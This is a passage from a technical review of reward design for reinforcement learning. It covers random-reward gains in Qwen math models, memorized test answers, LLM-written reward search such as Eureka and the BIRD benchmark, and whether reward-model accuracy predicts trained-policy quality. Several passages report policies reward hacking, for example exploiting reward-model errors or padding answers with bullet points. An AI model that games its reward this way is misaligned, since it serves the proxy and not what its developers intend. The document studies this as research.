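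A single training run uses a limited number of coin flips, so its updates don't cancel exactly and the policy drifts. The gain must come from this drift or from some part of the algorithm that the equation leaves out. In either case, the improvement has to draw on something the model could already do.

### Clipping

The equation leaves out clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping stops them from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set limit. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the limit was 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

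Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and its reasoning relied on predicted output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. The Llama models and the base OLMo model never wrote code, and another version of OLMo almost always wrote it but was less accurate with it.

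Shao and colleagues also made the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, while most models outside the Qwen family got worse. When they prevented clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy on average, though some individual runs still improved a lot. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and conclude that these gains don't reflect a real improvement in capability.

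*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a different view of clipping. In its runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary part averages out to zero, while the correction doesn't and could still add up. The training runs are more convincing, because accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

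Their own explanation is that stronger models benefit more. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, a perfect checker gives the correct ones a combined reward of $n(G-n)/G$ above the group's mean. Random rewards remove this advantage on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The smaller loss helps explain why a strong model trains more smoothly under random rewards, but not why it would improve, because the correct answers still lose their entire advantage on average.

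Chen and colleagues did find gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. That run had no clipping, and it later became unstable and collapsed. A run with clipping also improved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, and the 7B model made little progress when trained on harder problems.

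### Memorized test answers

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. MATH-500 is older than the model, and its problems are widely available online. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that when researchers showed models only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

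*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorized. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Training was unstable with random or wrong-answer rewards, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards, which are given for incorrect answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, it became more confident of the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo got worse at both kinds of prediction. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of memorized answers to a few middle layers by copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one. They could then strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity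 of particular neurons.

This is good evidence that memorization contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but memorization may not explain every gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues cite their Llama result as evidence against memorization, but they also say that both models behind that version of Llama showed signs of contamination. Yan and colleagues themselves found a small improvement on a newer, uncontaminated test. The model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong-answer and random rewards, so it may only have learned to present its answers better.

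### Ability already in the model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, improved performance on synthetic arithmetic problems with random rewards, and leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for gains on such problems. They used versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. An early version hardly improved even with correct rewards. A version from the end of the main training phase started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. After a little more training on selected, higher-quality data, the model started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards.

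The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across 12 versions from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

To separate the model from the answers it trains on, Mao and colleagues had the versions from just before and just after the switch to the selected data each write a set of answers. They assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination:

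| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the gains must depend on the model itself as well as on the quality of the answers.

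In another experiment, they replaced each arithmetic question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no question to answer during training, so it can only have become better at using skills it already had.

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct. The proof requires that nothing else in training depends on correctness, including the choice of which run to keep. A designer who trains 32 models on coin-flip rewards and keeps the best one has used the correct answers to choose it, so the average gain is a fairer measure of what random rewards can do than the 68.5%.

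The explanations can all be partly right, since clipping or drift could bring out either memorized answers or real skills. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

### A random-reward baseline

A coin-flip reward gives every policy the same expected return, so it is worthless under the fidelity standard, and the designer can see this without training anything. It rates highly for Qwen on MATH-500 under a literal reading of the policy standard, because the policy improved, but that improvement came from pretraining and perhaps from the algorithm.

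Defenders of the policy standard can fix this by comparing each reward with a random one. With $S(L(E,R))$ again standing for the score of the policy that the learner produces from reward *R*, the reward's own contribution is

$$\Delta(R) = S(L(E,R)) - S(L(E,R_{\text{random}}))$$

A simple way to get $R_{\text{random}}$ is to shuffle the real rewards among the answers in each group. This keeps the number of rewarded answers and the size of the advantages the same, and removes only the connection between an answer and its reward.

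Shao and colleagues used coin flips instead of shuffling, but their results show roughly how much difference a random baseline makes. The ground-truth reward raises the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, which is only 7.7 points more than the random reward does. The majority-vote reward beats the random one by 5.7 points and the wrong-answer reward beats it by 2.7, while the format reward does 7.6 points worse. For OLMo at the end of its main training phase, the correct reward beats the random one by about 75 points, so nearly all of the gain there is due to the correct reward.

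The comparison needs several runs of each kind, because one lucky run with random rewards could make a useful reward look worthless. It also needs the untrained model as a second baseline, because random rewards sometimes make a model worse, and almost any other reward would then look good by comparison.

The untrained model should also have a good prompt in these comparisons. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues' own tests support this objection. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards.

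To build a random-reward baseline for a curiosity bonus, the designer could shuffle the bonuses among the steps of an episode. In the maze without a television, the real bonus would probably beat the shuffled one easily, since it leads the agent to rooms it hasn't seen. The designer would then conclude that curiosity helps the agent find the goal, even though the bonus doesn't depend on the goal. The designer couldn't use this result to predict what happens when someone adds a television, and would have to repeat the comparison in each new environment.

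## Choosing rewards by training policies on them

A random-reward baseline can show how much a reward contributed to a policy's score, but the designer first needs a reward to test. Under the policy standard, a simple way to find one is to train policies on many candidate rewards and keep the reward whose policy scores best. Language models can now write the candidates, so the search takes little human effort but still a lot of training.

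### The search loop

Most current methods follow the same loop, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* set out in October 2026:

1. Propose: a language model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. Screen: automatic checks reject programs that crash or return invalid numbers. Some methods also check that a reward ranks successful trajectories above failed ones.
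3. Train: the learner trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. Score: the task measure grades each policy. In some methods, a vision-language model grades videos of the policy instead.
5. Select: the search keeps the best reward, or a group of good ones.
6. Revise: the language model sees how training went and writes new candidates, which go back to step 2.

In one search, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, and all eight passed the automatic checks. The researchers trained a policy on each reward for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. The search kept the reward that produced the best policy, and the language model revised it after seeing how the values of its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training.

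The automatic checks couldn't have predicted this gap, because they only showed that each program ran and returned sensible numbers. But each reward had only one training run, so some of the gap may be luck. Luck also makes the winner of a search look better than it is. If 40 equally good rewards had scores that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 11 points above the average. The designer can correct for this by training new policies on the winning reward.

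### From exhaustive search to tuned weights

Singh and colleagues exhaustively searched 3,240 rewards in Hungry Thirsty, but exhaustive search is possible only for very simple rewards. Suppose a reward function gives one of ten values to each combination of yes-or-no facts about the state. Two facts make four combinations and 10,000 possible reward functions, while three facts make eight combinations and 100 million possible reward functions.

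*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) uses a search method that keeps a population of programs and makes new ones by altering and recombining those that score best. In Hungry Thirsty, an evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, which could use only a fixed set of values. The evolutionary search was only a little slower with up to four irrelevant variables added.

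Gradient methods get more information from each run. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) worked backwards through an agent's lifetime to calculate how a small change in each reward would have changed its fitness, then adjusted the rewards accordingly. Starting from random rewards in Hungry Thirsty, they almost matched the exhaustive search after a little over 100 lifetimes, in minutes instead of hours. If an agent earned no fitness in its lifetime, there was no gradient to follow, so they changed the rewards at random. Sorg, Lewis and Singh's gradient method, which Bratman and colleagues later used, adjusts the reward while the agent is running.

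Dabney and Barto also rewarded an agent in a three-room grid with the optimal value function, which measures how good each state is for reaching the goal. The agent did no better than with random negative rewards. It seems to have found a loop of states with positive rewards and stayed there. The same function makes an ideal shaping potential, because potential-based shaping rewards cancel out around a loop.

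Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied reward search to simulated robots. Their system, AutoRL, kept the terms of each robot's standard reward and searched for better weights. It trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, and used earlier results to choose the next weights. With one learning algorithm, tuning the reward worked better than tuning the learner's settings on all four tasks. The gain was 489% for a humanoid whose task was to travel as far as possible. With a second algorithm, tuning the reward worked better on two of the four.

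### Eureka

AutoRL could reweight a reward's terms but not invent new ones. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the entire reward function. GPT-4 received the task description and the code for the robot's observations, but not the benchmark's own reward. For each task, the researchers tested 400 candidate rewards, running five searches of five rounds with 16 rewards per round.

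After each round, GPT-4 received the code of the best reward and a record of how the task score and each of the reward's terms had changed during training. This record helped GPT-4 identify which part of the reward to change. When GPT-4 received only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared the final rewards with ones experts wrote for the same 29 simulated tasks. They trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of luck. Eureka's rewards trained better policies on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score before averaging so that a few very large gains wouldn't dominate. The learner's settings suited the experts' rewards, so they probably didn't favor Eureka. But the comparison doesn't show how well the experts would have done with 400 candidates and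 the same feedback.

Eureka could also start from a reward written by a person. In a task where two robot hands pour water from a kettle, policies trained on the human-written reward succeeded 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suspect that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

A search that judges rewards by their policies can also accept a reward with an obvious mistake. In one task, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. GPT-4's first reward led to a score of 9.29. It then added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the score rose to 10.43. For a spinning speed $\omega$ above 5, the penalty was

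$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

This is almost 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so the reward barely penalizes the fastest spinning. A designer checking the reward for fidelity would have caught this error. The search kept the reward because its policy scored higher, though each score came from a single training run.

Even a good reward didn't always produce a good policy. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to spin a pen in two stages, using the same reward function in both. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the spinning pattern. After both stages, it could spin the pen many times in a row. When they skipped the first stage, it couldn't complete a single spin.

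### How Eureka's rewards compare with human ones

For nine of the tasks, Ma and colleagues also measured how similar Eureka's rewards were to the human ones. They recorded every transition during training, calculated both rewards for each and took the correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards but trained better policies. The correlations tended to be lower on harder tasks, perhaps because human rewards for those tasks leave more room for improvement. Two of Eureka's rewards correlated negatively with the human rewards, at −0.26 and −0.30, but trained much better policies than the human rewards did.

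This looks like strong evidence against the fidelity standard, but the comparison is with a human-written reward, which may itself be a poor match for what the designer wants. The reward with a correlation of −0.30 was for opening a drawer. It paid up to 1 for bringing the gripper to the handle, up to 1 for closing the fingers around it, and

$$e^{20d}$$

for opening the drawer by a distance *d*. The task measure counts an opening of more than 0.39 as a success. At that distance, the last term is about 2,440, so nearly all the reward comes from opening the drawer. It is arguably quite faithful to the task, despite its negative correlation with the expert's reward.

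Shaping also changes a plain correlation, whereas EPIC removes its effect. In the three-state world from the section on reward distances, shaping with potentials of 12, 6 and 0 for start, middle and goal produces a reward that has a correlation of −0.14 with the original, even though the two rank all policies the same way. Low correlations therefore don't show that Eureka's rewards expressed different goals.

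### Reducing the cost

| Search | Rewards to test by training |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search in Hungry Thirsty | 3,240 |
| AutoRL, per task | Up to 1,000 |
| Eureka, five searches of one task | 400 |
| Eureka, one search in the 2026 benchmark | 40 |
| CARD, one search in the 2026 benchmark | 4 |

A lifetime in Hungry Thirsty takes far less computation than training a simulated robot hand. One Eureka search took up to a day on eight A100 data-center chips.

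CARD reduces training by writing one reward per round and checking it against stored trajectories. It trains a policy on the reward only if the reward scores successful trajectories above failed ones. This is a fidelity test, much like Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing with staying parked.

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) take this further in *EvoNav*, for robots that navigate through crowds. They first rank recorded trajectories by simple rules that prioritize success, then measure how well each reward reproduces that ranking, which takes minutes and requires no policy training. They then briefly train small policies on the rewards that pass this check, and run full training only at the end.

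In a simulation with randomized human behavior, EvoNav's policy reached its goal 93.2% of the time, CARD's 91.4%, and Eureka's 86.7%. A policy trained on a hand-designed reward succeeded 89.4% of the time, so Eureka doesn't always beat human designers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screening, because the methods also revise their rewards differently.

Screening candidate rewards is useful only if some of them fail. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a check, tried while developing a new method, of whether each reward gave a higher total to an expert policy than to a random one. None of roughly 600 candidates failed, so the check was dropped.

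Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, try to choose better candidates. Eureka revises only the best reward from the previous round, so it can get stuck improving a mediocre design. RF-Agent stores all its rewards in a tree, where each reward's revisions branch off from it. At each branching point it follows the branch with the highest value of

$$\tilde Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

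where $\tilde Q$ reflects the task scores along that branch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The square root is larger for branches that the search has rarely visited, and *v* comes from the language model's own guess at how well a reward will work. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks over time, so the search explores early and later concentrates on what has worked. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier language-model methods on 17 tasks.

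### BIRD

These papers used different tasks, language models and training budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to fix this. BIRD expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program, so methods that share a step also share the code for it.

The researchers compared six methods: Eureka, RF-Agent, CARD, R\*, REvolve and Lee and colleagues' RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Of the 21 tasks, ten were Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, five were simpler movement tasks from MuJoCo, four involved a robot assisting a person, and two were for a humanoid. All the methods except CARD tested eight rewards per round for five rounds, or 40 per search. CARD trained four policies per search and ran only on the Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks. The main experiments, including those on two new methods described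 below, involved about 1,500 searches and roughly 55,000 trained policies.

REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but RDA did better on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. The advantage over Eureka that RF-Agent showed in its own paper didn't clearly reappear, although BIRD ran it for only five rounds instead of its usual 11, which may have hurt a method built for long searches. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than would be expected from its much smaller budget.

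Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The researchers also varied how Eureka divided 16 candidates between rounds. The division made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, testing all 16 in a single round did worst, so feedback from training helped on some of the harder tasks.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices, such as giving the language model tips on reward design or having it explain its idea before writing code. They switched each choice on in whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD it applied to, and measured the effect on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

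- using the version of the policy that earned the most of its own reward during training, instead of the final version;
- summarizing the training results for the language model;
- scoring candidates by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

With 30 tests, about one useless choice would probably look clearly helpful by chance. Many of the other effects were too uncertain to rule out a benefit. The first choice on the list doesn't change the reward function a policy trains on, so part of the improvement from a "reward search" can come from handling the policies better.

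The researchers also tried 24 combinations of choices on four robot-arm tasks. The best, ERA-U, improved on RDA's success rate on those tasks by 21 percentage points. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-U ranked second, behind a variant that uses the benchmark's own scoring. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development. These rankings are based on benchmark scores, and human raters found some of the high-scoring behavior unnatural.

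### Did better rewards come closer to the reference?

BIRD also directly tests whether reward distance predicts the quality of trained policies. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the benchmark's reference reward. They did this for Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method developed for the racing game Gran Turismo, with ten searches per task. They compared the rewards on transitions from policies that could already do the task.

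On Meta-World, the rewards chosen by Eureka, RDA and CARD were at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference, and those chosen by the Gran Turismo method were at about 0.3. Random rewards were at 0.65. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and 0.65 to about 0.16. On the MuJoCo tasks, the methods' rewards were at 0.3 to 0.45 and random rewards were at 0.74.

These results look very different from Eureka's weak correlations in 2023. EPIC removes shaping, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks, the language model and the sampled transitions also changed. The benchmarks are public, so Claude's training data may have included the reference rewards.

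More rounds of search generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, Eureka's and RDA's rewards also moved farther from the reference, the Gran Turismo method's stayed at the same distance, and CARD's moved closer.

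A reward's distance from the reference also had almost no relationship with how well the policies trained on it did. The correlation between distance and the policies' ranking within each task was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. Both should have been clearly negative if rewards closer to the reference trained better policies. On individual tasks, the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction.

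The search found rewards that trained better policies but were no more similar to the benchmark's own reward. A defender of the policy standard can take this as good evidence that a designer can't choose among plausible rewards by measuring their distance from a reference.

But the candidates were all fairly close to the reference, which limits what the correlation can show. Even if rewards at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 work about equally well, one at 0.65 could fail completely. The scores also varied little, since on six of the ten Meta-World tasks the published methods already did about as well as they could. And the reference reward is a hand-built guide for learning, so a reward could be further from the reference yet match the designer's utility better.

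A defender of the fidelity standard can also point out that the language model wrote rewards close to the reference in the first round, before it had seen any training results. Fidelity may matter for getting plausible candidates, and training may then be the only way to find out which ones the learner can use. The distance analysis can't confirm this, because it covers only the best reward from each round. A stronger test would include the rejected candidates, such as the button-press reward whose policy never succeeded, and check whether they were further from the reference than the best rewards.

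## Whether accurate reward models train better language models

In the BIRD benchmark, a reward's distance from the reference didn't predict how well its policies performed. Language-model developers usually rank reward models by accuracy, so they face the same question of whether accuracy predicts how well the trained models perform.

A typical reward model gives each answer *y* a reward *r(y)*, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

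$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the preferences in the training data as likely as possible. The model's accuracy is the share of new pairs that it ranks the same way people do.

Accuracy is only a rough measure of fidelity because it ignores how much better one response is than another. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher expected reward, just as two of the self-driving rewards ranked the drives correctly but penalized crashes too lightly.

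*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained policies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why accuracy might not be enough.

### Reward variance

Their explanation depends on reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the answers that the current policy is likely to write:

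$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers drawn independently from the policy, and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy is correct with probability *p*, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time, but about 0.001 for one that succeeds once in a thousand times. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a leaderboard that lists its variance must also name the policy.

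A more accurate reward model can produce a much lower reward variance. Suppose a language model writes answer A 60% of the time and a better answer, B, 40% of the time, and almost never writes the best answer, C. One reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 1. Its accuracy is perfect, but its variance is only 0.000024. Another gives rewards of 0, 1 and 0. It orders only one of the three pairs correctly, but its variance is 0.24, or 10,000 times as large. Training with the second reward model would quickly lead the language model to write B, but never C.

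### Three theorems

A simple case shows why low variance slows learning. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer and computes the answer's probability $\pi(y)$ from these scores. The gradient for each score is $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$, so the squared length of the whole gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \text{Var}(r)$$

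The inequality holds because no probability is greater than 1. When the variance is tiny, small changes to the policy can't raise the reward by much.

Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient also can't grow quickly from such a start, even in a real language model. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 10,000 therefore makes the minimum time about 22 times as long. This applies to improvement in the true reward as well as in the reward model's own. It is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) adds a bound in the other direction for REINFORCE, where the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance. That bound concerns the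 reward used in training, which may not be the true one.

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One orders every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to all the answers the policy is likely to write, so the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The other orders almost every pair incorrectly but gives a high reward to a single good answer, and the true reward then rises in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of that answer. Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others, but they don't conclude that accuracy is harmful.

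In the third theorem, two reward models reward different good answers. Some starting policies almost never write the first answer, and others almost never write the second. Training with either reward model improves one group of policies quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, even though all the policies start with the same average true reward. No single ranking of the two reward models is therefore right for both groups.

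The second and third theorems assume the simple policy with one score per answer, and all three assume exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples, so multiplying all the rewards by a large number to raise their variance also amplifies the noise in the estimates. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

### An experiment with a known true reward

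They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the true reward, so they could measure true improvement directly. They trained five reward models on preferences labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose answers were on-policy, meaning written by Pythia itself, the policy in training. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order, and normalized all the rewards to the same scale.

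| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with a reward model's variance and −0.283 with its accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

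These correlations come from only six reward models. In the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers fall together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The negative correlation depends heavily on the squeezed model, which was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship.

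The comparison with ArmoRM, the true reward, is more persuasive. ArmoRM had lower variance than any of the five ordinary reward models used as proxies, and for the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gains from the proxies leveled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy learned to exploit their errors. A designer who plans a short run could therefore do better with a less faithful reward, even when the true one is available.

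High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model, as the third theorem predicts.

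### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with real tasks. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. They measured the average score on nine tasks after each training run and compared it with the model's score of 54.1 before training.

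They also tested the reward models in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The language model writes N answers, here 16, and the reward model picks the one to use.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones of the same kind | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
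| Two built from Tulu, with other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their scores can't be compared with each other.)

The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies they trained differed by only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5, and the policy trained with the lowest-scoring model reached 60.2. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.26, but the policies differed so little that this could easily be noise. The three weak reward models, deliberately trained on reversed preferences, produced worse policies, so accuracy still mattered at the bottom of the range.

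Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. This hides differences in learning speed, the subject of the variance theorems, and so makes the policies look more alike than they would at a fixed point in training.

The reward models built from Llama, in the last row of the table, scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, yet training on them barely improved Tulu. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy and learn from similar prompts. Sharing a base model may not be enough, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct do. The cause isn't certain, but reward models slightly favor answers from their own line of models and may also judge unfamiliar answers poorly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language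 model rather than download the reward model itself.

### Picking the best of several answers

Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 score was 0.87. Accuracy matters more for best-of-N sampling because it uses only the order of the rewards. Given answers A and B from the earlier example, a reward model that scores them 0.50 and 0.51 picks B, and so does one that scores them 0 and 1. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, whatever its variance.

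Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy can't learn to produce answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but policies trained with PPO on two of them quickly got worse through reward hacking.

A reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers is what matters for training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained a reward model for image captions on checked outputs from the policy. The reward model got better at picking captions, although its benchmark accuracy fell.

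### Errors that help

Some of the same researchers went further in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), arguing that errors in a reward can speed up learning. They study a policy that often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 79%. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's advantage is 1.62 and the mediocre one's is 1.42. But the update multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, which gives 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre answer first. Once it writes little else, the reward variance is close to zero and learning stalls.

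Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer then has a positive advantage, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The example also shows that higher reward variance does not always predict faster progress, since the policy reaches the best answer much sooner under the faulty reward, whose initial variance is only 0.04, than under the true reward, whose initial variance is 0.54.

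Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer the policy almost never writes. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted accuracy to ignore a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still get less than the policy's average reward, since training is unlikely to reinforce those answers. They tested this by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor of improvement than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

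### Stricter tests of fidelity

Accuracy may poorly predict how good the resulting policy is because it is too weak a test of fidelity. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

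On one benchmark, RRM-32B had unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when a user describes freezing during a presentation, a reward model might correctly prefer the kinder reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy could exploit that by adding bullet points to everything.

Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reward model's reasons for it also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score's correlation with the trained policies' performance was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. This is the best evidence here that fidelity can predict training results, but the contrast depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. Across the other six, the correlations on the same benchmark are about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary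 accuracy. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also judged whether the reasons matched them.

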